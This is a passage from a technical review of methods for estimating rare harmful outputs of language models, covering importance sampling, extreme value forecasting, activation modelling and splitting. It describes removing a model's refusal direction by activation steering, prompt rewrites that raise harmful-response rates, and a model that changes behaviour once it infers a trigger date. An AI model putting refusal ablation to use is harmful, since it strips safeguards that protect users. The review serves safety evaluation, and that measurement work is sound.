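A model that seems to refuse a question reliably may still give a harmful answer once in a few thousand attempts. To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often.

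They made the copy by activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They recorded the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction r, scaled to length 1, that is associated with refusing. At every layer and token, the altered copy replaces the activations h with

h − λ(r·h)r,

which removes a fraction λ of their component along r. With λ = 0 the copy is the original model, and with λ = 1 it has lost the refusal direction completely. Nobody has to know how the model decides to refuse, only a direction that influences the decision.

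Each harmful response x then gets the usual weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original model's probability and q is the copy's. The weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches between the two models multiply over a long response, as Au and Beck found for structures with a thousand random inputs. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the logarithm of the weight for a 300-token response has a standard deviation of 8.7, and typical weights differ by factors of thousands.

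Angell and colleagues reduced the mismatch in two ways. They used the altered copy only for the first tokens of a response and let the original model write the rest, for which the ratios are exactly 1. Altering only the opening makes sense because a model that refuses usually does so there. They also drew those first tokens from a mixture of the two models' probabilities, which keeps every response the original model could write possible. This mixture gives weaker protection against large weights than mixing whole samples. If the original model supplies half the probability at each of 20 tokens, a weight can still reach 2²⁰, or about a million.

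They used the cross-entropy method to choose the length of the steered opening, the proportions of the mixture and λ. This method uses preliminary samples to find the settings that make the harmful responses most probable, with each response weighted by how likely it is in the original model. They chose the settings using a tenth of the questions and applied them to all the questions.

With 500 to 1,000 samples per question, the estimates generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples, 10 to 20 times as many. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 500 direct samples would have a 5% chance of containing any harmful responses. The method also worked on harmless questions for two other behaviours, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. It reduced the number of samples needed more for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

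The comparison becomes unreliable for probabilities near 10⁻⁴, where 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful response on average. Angell and colleagues also left out questions for which direct sampling found no harmful responses. A question with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ therefore enters the comparison only about one time in ten, and when it does, direct sampling gives it a reference value of at least 10⁻⁴. An exactly correct importance sampling estimate would then look at least ten times too low. The saving for rarer responses could be much larger than 20 times, but this test cannot show it.

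The smallest nonzero estimate listed is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², for a harmful response from Phi-4 to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. At that rate, direct sampling would take about 200 billion responses to find one harmful one. The estimate is an average of up to 1,000 weights, so no harmful response in the sample can have had a weight above 5 × 10⁻⁹. This means the steered model was at least 200 million times as likely as Phi-4 to write each of them. Phi-4 may almost never answer this question harmfully, or it may do so in ways that the steered model rarely produces. In the second case, the estimate would be far too low, as when an importance sampler misses a failure region. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same question is exactly zero.

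The probability of a harmful response can differ greatly between prompts with the same meaning, so an accurate estimate for one is a poor guide to the others. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to break the safeguards. The riskiest rewrite of the question about gender had an estimated probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³ for Phi-4 and 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the risk, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each prompt 100 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 11% of 100 original questions and 61% of their riskiest rewrites.

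The estimates also depend on the judge. If it wrongly flags one harmless refusal in 10,000, a perfectly safe model will appear to have a risk of 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and might miss harm produced by a capable misaligned model. Their experiments cover single questions to models that answer without intermediate reasoning. If the steering continued throughout a long chain of reasoning or a conversation of many turns, the weights would be harder to control.

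### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the logits of an ordinary model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a less safe copy that has no refusal direction. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several proportions where compliance is common enough to count. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the ordinary model, so they extend the line to estimate the ordinary model's compliance rate.

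This avoids importance weights, but the estimate is biased if the line bends beyond the last measurement. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an empirical pattern. They tested the method on requests that the ordinary model refused 100 times out of 100, to see whether it could pick out those with at least one compliant response in 100,000. It ranked the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling from the copy.

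This test scores only how well the requests are ranked, so estimates that were all a thousand times too low would do as well as accurate ones. The importance sampler in the comparison also drew every token from the fully altered copy, without the shorter steering and mixing that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

### From a few prompts to many

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the variation between prompts. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, measure p(c) for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the highest p(c) among tens of thousands of prompts from the same source.

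They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws from one distribution approaches one of three families of distributions, whatever the original distribution looks like in the middle. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which structural engineers also use for the heaviest load in a year. They first convert each probability to a score

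ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. In the Gumbel case, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is nearly a straight line for high scores:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is the one at which the left side equals ln(1/n), so

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this score back into a probability pₙ gives

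−ln pₙ = C n^(1/a), where C = exp(b/a).

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies the logarithm of the risk by the same fraction. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so the fraction is two thirds. At one prompt in 10,000 the exponent is 2.67, a risk of 0.2%, and at one in 100,000 it is 1.78, a risk of 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the few riskiest prompts. If the risk at one in 1,000 were 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead, the forecast at one in 100,000 would be 3.9%.

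The main test concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to obtain the instructions from versions of Anthropic's Claude. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which they could compute without sampling any responses. They compared their forecasts with those from a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the prompts. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

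| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a given risk | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one target output, with one response per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve is least accurate for the share of prompts above a given risk. It fails in the tail here, as it did for the coin tosses.

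The better method still makes large errors. Its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, although 72% of its forecasts for the highest risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Some error is unavoidable because the highest risk among n prompts is random. Even if pₙ were exactly right, the highest risk would exceed it about 63% of the time. The actual forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

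The forecasts were closer in a smaller test that counted harmful responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku directly, with an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. But with 100 responses per prompt, this test could usually measure only risks between 1% and 100%, so the possible errors were much smaller. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure each prompt's risk with less compute. Angell and colleagues' estimates could be used for this if they are accurate for the riskiest prompts, which determine the fit.

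The method also assumes that prompts in the evaluation and in real use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test the method when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. They extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many prompts as they evaluated, while a widely used model receives billions of queries.

Even when the distribution stays the same, the ten riskiest prompts in an evaluation may all cause harm in the same way. In Hilton's example, a model behaves completely differently once it infers that 2032 has arrived. If one prompt in 50,000 triggered a change like this, a sample of 1,000 prompts would have a 98% chance of containing none of them, and the line would then be fitted only to ordinary prompts. A million prompts would include about 20 that trigger the change.

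## Estimating without search by modelling a network's activations

The importance samplers that Wu and Hilton tested return an estimate of zero unless they find an input that triggers the rare output. An analyst can avoid this search by modelling the distribution of the network's activations and calculating the probability of the rare output from that model. Physicists similarly calculate the pressure of a gas from its density and temperature without following any molecule. If the modelled distribution is wrong, the estimate will be biased.

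### Passing a bell curve through the layers

The simplest description of the activations is a normal distribution, which needs only their means and the covariance of each pair. Suppose the inputs are normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The first layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W. The results are also normal, with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, so this step is exact.

The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each number. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a number is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, its mean after ReLU is

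mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Similar formulas give the new variances and covariances. The numbers are no longer normal, since many of them are now exactly zero, but the method treats them as normal and passes their means and covariances to the next layer. That layer adds up many of them, which usually makes the bell curve roughly right again. At the output, the analyst reads the tail probability off the final curve. According to Wu and colleagues, this line of work goes back at least to formulas that Frey and Hinton published in 1999.

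As with the coin tosses, the bell curve is reliable only near the middle. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 independent standard normal numbers, each passed through ReLU. The sum exceeds its mean by two standard deviations with a probability of about 2.7%, and the bell curve gives 2.3%. At six standard deviations, the bell curve underestimates the probability by a factor of about 50. The Edgeworth expansion, a standard series in statistics, improves the fit by correcting the bell curve for the third and fourth cumulants, which measure how lopsided a distribution is and how heavy its tails are.

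| Information used | Probability of exceeding the mean by six standard deviations | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 53 |
| Third cumulant as well | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| Fourth cumulant as well | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 |
| Whole distribution | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |

### The presumption of independence

No practical description can include every way in which thousands of activations depend on each other. The Alignment Research Center's approach is to presume that quantities are independent until there is a specific reason to think otherwise, then correct the estimate accordingly.

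In one of its illustrations, an output requires 20 features to be active at once. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some property of the input, and each of these 20 is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

Now suppose that one input in a million has a property that activates all 20 features together. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁶, which is 34 orders of magnitude higher than if the features were independent. Each feature is still active on almost exactly 1% of inputs. Any two are active together on 0.0101% of inputs instead of 0.0100%, a correlation of about 0.0001. An analyst who measured the means and covariances from 65,536 inputs, the number of model runs that Wu and Hilton allowed each method, would have a 94% chance of never drawing an input with the property.

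### What large deviation theorems cover

Mathematicians can calculate the tail exactly, to leading order in the exponent, for wide networks with random weights. *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Vogel, 2024) considers a fixed, finite set of inputs and networks whose weights and biases are independent normal variables, as they typically are before training. As the hidden layers get wider, the probability that the outputs, divided by √n, are near z shrinks like exp(−n I(z)), where n is the width of the hidden layer that grows most slowly.

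For one input and one output, the rate function has the form

I(z) = minimum over g of [C(g) + z²/(2g)].

Given the values in the last hidden layer, the output is normally distributed, because it is a sum of those values multiplied by normally distributed weights. Its variance g depends on an average over the neurons in that layer. An extreme output z can therefore arise from extreme weights in the last step, from an unusually active hidden layer that raises g, or from both. The term z²/(2g) measures how improbable the weights are, and C(g) measures how improbable the hidden layer is. The rate function is the minimum of their sum over g. C(g) is itself a minimum over the possible values in the earlier layers, so the full minimisation finds the most likely way for the whole network to produce z.

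Earlier theorems covered only bounded, continuous activation functions. ReLU is harder to handle because g then involves squares of normal variables, and the expected value of exp(kX²) is infinite when k is large enough. If the activation function grows faster than linearly, the corresponding expected value is infinite for every positive k, and the probability no longer falls exponentially with n.

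Vogel's theorems fix the inputs and vary the weights, whereas low-probability estimation for a finished network fixes the weights and varies the inputs. Suppose one network in a million gives a harmful answer to every input, and the rest never do. For any chosen input, the probability of harm over random weights is 10⁻⁶, but for any particular network, the probability over random inputs is either 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues point out that nearly all the mathematics of wide random networks concerns random weights, while they need an algorithm that takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over inputs.

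### Cumulant propagation

Their algorithm extends the layer-by-layer method from means and covariances to higher cumulants. The first-order cumulants κ(X) are the means, and the second-order cumulants κ(X, Y) are the covariances. The third-order cumulant of three activations is whatever part of E[XYZ] the lower orders don't account for:

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

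A normal distribution's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher-order cumulants of a network's activations measure how the activations depart from normality.

The analyst chooses a maximum order K and starts from the cumulants of the inputs. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes cumulants in a simple way, because a cumulant of sums is the matching sum of cumulants. The nonlinear function is harder, so the algorithm approximates it by a polynomial, using a Hermite expansion. The Hermite polynomials 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on are uncorrelated with each other when x is standard normal. For ReLU, the expansion begins

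max(x, 0) ≈ 0.40 + 0.50x + 0.20(x² − 1) − 0.017(x⁴ − 6x² + 3) + ...

Cutting the series off at a given degree leaves the polynomial of that degree with the smallest average squared error under the bell curve. A combinatorial formula then gives the cumulants of the layer's outputs from the polynomial's coefficients and the cumulants of the layer's inputs. The first-order cumulant at the end of the network is the estimate of the average output, obtained without running any inputs through the network.

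A direct version of this fails. In a random network of width n, two different neurons have a covariance of about 1/√n, so the dropped terms that contain higher powers of this covariance are small. But a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network widens, so the dropped terms that contain it do not shrink either. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of the nonlinear function as well as the function itself. For odd K, they also keep one number that summarises the next order up. When they left out these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

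With them, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ. For K = 2, the algorithm takes about as much computation as n direct samples, but its error is about 1/n² instead of about 1/n. In general, sampling needs a number of operations proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The fastest version of the algorithm needs a number proportional to n/ε², provided ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, and it averages the error over random weights.

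Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion direct samples as the reference. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the fastest versions beat direct sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, which would mean that a deeper network has to be wider for the method to help. Comparing by arithmetic operations also favours their method, because steps that account for few of those operations currently take up most of its running time.

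For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. With K = 3, the method took about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples. That many samples are of little use for estimating probabilities below about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The method's relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, and it outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was close to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

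This is good evidence that one can estimate a tail without observing it, but the setting was favourable because the inputs were normally distributed and the networks were untrained. Training selects weights that work together, and the argument for dropping high-order cumulants assumes that they don't. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees no longer apply once training begins.

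They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect that finding the structured part would require a record of training. They would also need a way to handle inputs that are available only as examples, such as real text.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton ran each trained language model on 65,536 random inputs and fitted a distribution to the activations they observed. They call this method activation extrapolation. It is less ambitious than deriving the distribution of activations from the weights.

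Their main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses only the activations just before the model's last step, a list of 512 numbers in these models. The last step multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get the logits. The model outputs the target token when that token's logit is higher than each of the other 48,261 tokens' logits. Because the last step is linear, each of these comparisons divides the space of activations along a flat boundary, so the activations that produce the token form a convex region.

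Wu and Hilton first whiten the activations, shifting and rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. They then find the point nearest the origin in the region of activations that produce the token. If the whitened activations were normal, this would be the most probable point in the region, which structural engineers call the design point. Because the region is convex, it has only one nearest point, so there is no second design point to overlook, and all the uncertainty comes from the distribution of the activations.

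An engineer using FORM would estimate the probability as Φ(−β), where β is the distance to that point. Wu and Hilton use only the direction to the point. They split each sampled activation into a component a along that direction and a remainder b. Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated. The method also assumes that they are independent, so that the a from one input can be combined with the b from any other. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the token. For each b, the values of a that produce the token form a single interval, so the program can sort the a values and count how many fall inside instead of checking every pair.

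The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute. Suppose both are standard normal numbers. If the token appears when a alone exceeds 10, recombining doesn't help, and about 1/p samples are still necessary. If it appears when a + b exceeds 14.1, which is equally unlikely, each part only has to reach about 7, and about 1/√p samples are enough. For p = 10⁻⁹, that means about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. The remainder, b, has 511 dimensions and a has only one, so for most directions b would contribute nearly everything. To make the split more even, Wu and Hilton tried several directions and chose that of the nearest point.

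A simple baseline fits a bell curve to the target's logit minus the highest logit. This difference is never above zero, so a bell curve can't match its distribution exactly. The baseline therefore uses a version of the formula with adjustable constants, which are fitted to the known probabilities.

The table gives the Itakura–Saito loss averaged over the eight input distributions. Lower is better. The first row is the loss from giving every token the same estimate, chosen to minimize the loss.

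| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, and the bell curve was barely better than a constant. Quadratic Logit Decomposition had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model. Many more samples improved its estimates, but its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling. An uneven split between a and b should stop mattering with enough samples, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the presumption of independence.

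In this comparison, Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the same 65,536 model runs for all 256 target tokens, while the importance samplers start again for each token and so need at least 256 times as many runs in total.

Wu and Hilton also give a reason to pursue activation extrapolation even though importance sampling outperformed it. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means training it on the triggering inputs that the sampler found, which amounts to adversarial training. Training against an estimate based on activations could reduce the probability of a behaviour that nobody has managed to trigger.

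### Splitting inside a fitted distribution

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests another method on the same benchmark. The method fits a distribution to the whitened activations and uses splitting to estimate how much of its probability lies in the region that produces the target token. Each activation's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The method starts with 2,000 artificial activations, keeps the top-scoring 40% at each level, and moves each copy of these up to 900 times. It takes about 23 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

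The program adjusts activations instead of tokens, so it can make smaller changes than text allows. But some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text, and the estimate still counts them.

Parulekar and Liu model each coordinate as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom. Its distribution resembles a normal distribution near the center but has much heavier tails. Such a variable exceeds 6 with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁹ for a standard normal variable. They chose this distribution by testing settings on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which direct sampling can measure. In matched settings, the loss with a normal distribution was a median of 5.12 times as high.

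### How the penalty decides the ranking

Parulekar and Liu also changed how to score the estimates. Instead of raising estimates of zero with a fitted curve, as Wu and Hilton did, they leave the estimates as they are and use a family of losses that stay finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With α = 1.5, an estimate a thousand times too high and one a thousand times too low both have a loss of about 59. With α = 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε, the first has a loss of about 6 and the second about 990.

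| Method | Average loss with α = 1.5 (one, two and four layers) | Average loss with α = 2 (one, two and four layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting with Student-t fit | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 860 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

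Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, though only narrowly on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition does best when underestimates are penalised more, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates are closer to the truth on average, but a few are far too low, and with α = 2 those few dominate the average penalty. Someone checking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but overestimates that come from a faulty independence assumption are not guaranteed to recur.

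Importance sampling, which performed best in Wu and Hilton's evaluation, now comes last. Its samplers often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, and the loss for the resulting zeros depends heavily on ε. At the values Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ gives a loss of about 3,400 with α = 1.5 and about 30 million with α = 2. The last two rows of the table therefore mostly reflect how often the samplers returned zero, rather than how accurate they were when they found a triggering input.

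Parulekar and Liu fixed an error in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results in the comparison with splitting. When they removed the tokens with the least certain reference values, splitting no longer consistently did better with α = 1.5. Its advantage was concentrated among the rarest tokens.

Splitting also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer model, one estimate took about 400 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Quadratic Logit Decomposition once the shared activations were available. Based on operation counts, one splitting estimate uses as much computation as about eight million direct runs of the model. Each direct run can be used for every token, but splitting needs a separate estimate for each one. Splitting estimates for 256 tokens therefore use as much computation as roughly two billion direct runs, about half the number used to compute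 the reference values. With that much computation, direct sampling would be more accurate for most of this benchmark, and splitting could only be worthwhile for fewer tokens or much rarer ones.

### Tracing the underestimates to the tail

Splitting can give a low estimate because the population doesn't spread properly through each level, or because the fitted distribution puts too little probability in the region where the event occurs. Parulekar and Liu looked for signs of the first problem and found none. The program accepted close to the intended 57% of moves. In the runs they examined, scores became nearly unrelated to their earlier values after about 9 to 13 moves, out of 900 per level. Five repeated runs on the same token typically agreed to within about 25%, so they were repeating nearly the same error, while the errors for different tokens varied by factors of between 5 and more than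 1,000.

Changing the fitted distribution had a much larger effect. For the two-layer model, they took 12 tokens from each of three input distributions and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. The hardest inputs were strings of hexadecimal characters.

| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low, hexadecimal inputs |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
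| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The choice made little difference on English words and Python code. Structural engineers face the same tail sensitivity problem with loads, but here the analyst can't tell which tail is right even with 65,536 observations.

Heavier tails may not be the only reason the estimates rose. The published algorithm gives each Student-t variable a scale of 1, so its variance is 3 with three degrees of freedom and 1.67 with five, while whitened activations have a variance of 1. If the test used the same scale, the distributions with heavier tails were also wider overall, and either difference could have raised the estimates.

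Parulekar and Liu also tried a Student-t distribution in which all the coordinates tend to be extreme together. With five degrees of freedom, it removed the one remaining severe underestimate among the 12 tokens (8%) on hexadecimal inputs. This suggests that the activations share causes that the independent fit leaves out, but a single token is weak evidence.

### The matching sampling principle

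These results raise the question of how much one must know about a trained network for this approach to work reliably. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle conjectures that it is enough to have the network's weights and an explanation of their structure that is no more than about as long as the weights. Given both, an algorithm should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as N direct samples would, in the time it takes to run the network N times.

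The algorithm has to be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure without relying on the tested inputs being typical. Suppose that, by a rough argument, a network outputs 1 half the time, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. Direct sampling would estimate an average close to 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would stay close to one half, because it has found nothing in the network's structure that implies the untested inputs also give 1. If the network does always output 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and the algorithm needs that explanation to give the right answer.

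By this standard, an explanation is sufficient if it includes all the structure that moves the average away from what the presumption of independence would give. It need not account for coincidences. If the output depends on only ten of a hundred binary inputs and otherwise looks random, the explanation only has to identify those ten, and the algorithm can then try all 1,024 combinations of their values. The conjecture requires the algorithm to answer a question chosen at random from many about the same network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

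For trained networks, the Center proposes building the explanation during training. A second program would follow each update, using about as much computation as the training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It would imply, for example, that one can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

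The conjecture is unproven, and the Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Even if the conjecture is true, matching sampling would not be enough for rare events. When the probability is below 1/N, guessing zero has a lower squared error than N direct samples, so an algorithm could meet the standard without using any information about the network. The Center hopes that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

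## Whether trained networks have the properties the methods relied on

Trained networks have structure that an estimator might exploit, but the methods from physics and engineering depend on particular kinds. The table lists six properties that made partial knowledge enough to estimate rare events in those fields.

| Property | Methods that rely on it | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Many weakly dependent parts | Large deviations theory, activation models | Molecules of a gas |
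| Few dominant routes to failure | FORM, SORM, importance sampling | A weak member under a heavy load |
| A score that rises gradually towards failure | Splitting, umbrella sampling | Size of a crystalline cluster |
| A known input distribution | FORM, importance sampling, splitting | Molecules at thermal equilibrium |
| A system that can be run to correct a coarse model | Importance sampling, splitting | Simulated hard spheres |
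| Failures not selected to escape the estimator | All of them | Earthquakes and wind |

### Many weakly dependent parts

Large deviations theory describes sums of many nearly independent contributions, none of which dominates. A logit looks like such a sum, because the network multiplies hundreds or thousands of activations by weights and adds the products. Quadratic Logit Decomposition also assumes that two parts of the activations are independent.

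An analyst can test for dominance by measuring how much of a logit's variance comes from its few largest terms, and for dependence by whitening the activations and counting how often two coordinates are extreme on the same input. Suppose each of 512 independent coordinates is more than three standard deviations from its mean on 0.27% of inputs. In 65,536 inputs, the expected number of joint extremes is about 0.5 for any one pair and about 62,500 for all 130,816 pairs combined. Twice that total would be clear evidence of shared causes. However, a cause that acts on one input in a million would usually not appear in the sample.

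Some activations are very large. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for "massive activations", coordinates with a magnitude above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token, and found them in 20 of 24 open models. The largest activation in a model ranged from the hundreds to about 700,000, depending on the model's family and architecture as well as its size.

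But an activation can be large without varying much across inputs. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations occur at a single token position and barely change from one input to another. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as implicit bias terms, meaning they act like constants the network adds. Subtracting the mean removes a constant, so the constant does not make the tail heavier.

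A large activation that takes the same values in every text can still account for most of the variance across tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions explain 50% to 90% of the variance there, while in other models it takes hundreds. Suppose that in every text, one coordinate is 8,000 at the first of 1,000 tokens and zero at the rest. Its variance across tokens is about 64,000. If 1,500 other coordinates have a variance of 1 each, this coordinate accounts for 98% of the total.

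The more relevant evidence comes from Parulekar and Liu, who looked at the activations just before the output in the small benchmark models. A few coordinates of these activations also varied between inputs by orders of magnitude more than the rest. Whitening puts all coordinates on the same scale but doesn't make them independent.

Developers may be able to avoid the outliers by changing the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that researchers trained this way without the usual outliers. Changing the architecture was less successful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate channel for their answer, but the outliers came back inside that channel. Even without outliers, a network's activations could share causes.

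Dependence can also come from the computation itself. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes both x and the answer to the second layer. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. An analyst who models one layer at a time and cannot analyze h treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a probability of one half. If an output required 30 such agreements, the same reasoning would give a probability of about 10⁻⁹, when the true probability is 1.

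### Few dominant routes to failure

FORM needs the nearest failure point, and importance sampling needs a distribution that covers every important failure region. An analyst can estimate how many kinds of failure a network has by running independent searches and comparing what they find. If two searches each find 50 kinds and have five in common, the second has found a tenth of the first's kinds. It has therefore probably found about a tenth of all kinds, which puts the total at about 500. If both searches favour the same easily found kinds, the true number is higher.

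Having many routes is not always a problem. If those 500 kinds are equally likely, the 95 that the searches found make up 19% of the total probability, and an estimate from them is only about five times too low. The error is much larger when a single undiscovered route accounts for most of the probability.

Networks seem to have many routes to failure. Wu and Hilton cite studies from 2019 and 2024 showing that a model adversarially trained on the failures one search method finds often still fails on inputs that another method finds.

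A more recent experiment shows the effect on probability estimates. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) set up two samplers, one using the method of Angell and colleagues, to estimate how often a small model writes a highly toxic story. Both came within 8% of the direct estimate, 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers then lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the direct estimate to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the same samples. Despite their accuracy on the original event, both samplers now gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on severely toxic stories and seldom drawn the milder ones that made up most of the larger event.

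### A score that rises gradually towards failure

Splitting works if samples with higher scores are more likely to go on to fail. For text, an analyst can adapt the physicists' committor test by taking partial responses with equal scores, having the model finish each one many times, and comparing how often each ends in failure. If the failure is very rare, the analyst would have to run this test on a milder version of the failure.

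Liu and colleagues used weighted ensemble sampling to study the problem. This method is a relative of splitting that physicists developed for molecular simulations. The program keeps a fixed number of partial stories, each with a weight. Every few tokens, it sorts them into groups, copies stories in groups that have few and drops some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the stories that end up toxic. A poor grouping can increase the estimate's variance but doesn't bias it.

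The table compares three ways of forming the groups, for a story opening with a direct estimate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The last column shows how many direct samples would match the accuracy of one weighted ensemble sample. The row for direct sampling is calculated from its known variance.

| Basis for the groups | Runs that returned zero | Worth in direct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
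| Toxicity score of the text so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Activations early on, toxicity score later | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| None (direct sampling) | about 84% | 1 |

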